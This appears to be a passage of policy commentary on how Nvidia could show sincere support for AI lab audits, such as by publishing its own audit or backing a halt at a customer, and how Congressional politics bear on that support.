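Nvidia's easiest step would be to publish its own audit. It could do so in 2027 without waiting for Congress, and the other signatories would then have to explain why they were keeping theirs private. Nvidia would give up little by publishing, so this would be only modest evidence of sincerity unless the report contained something embarrassing.

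If Nvidia backed a halt at a large customer, that would be much stronger evidence, because Nvidia could lose sales. Huang has already said, hypothetically, that laboratories should shut down if they can't contain their experiments. His response to an auditor's report about a real customer would test whether he meant it.

The political explanation can be tested from January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Warren promised at the hearing to fight there for limits on AI development. If Nvidia supports compulsory audits only when Congress is close to passing something stricter, it will probably be trying to stop the stricter bill. Its support would be more convincing if no stricter bill were under consideration.
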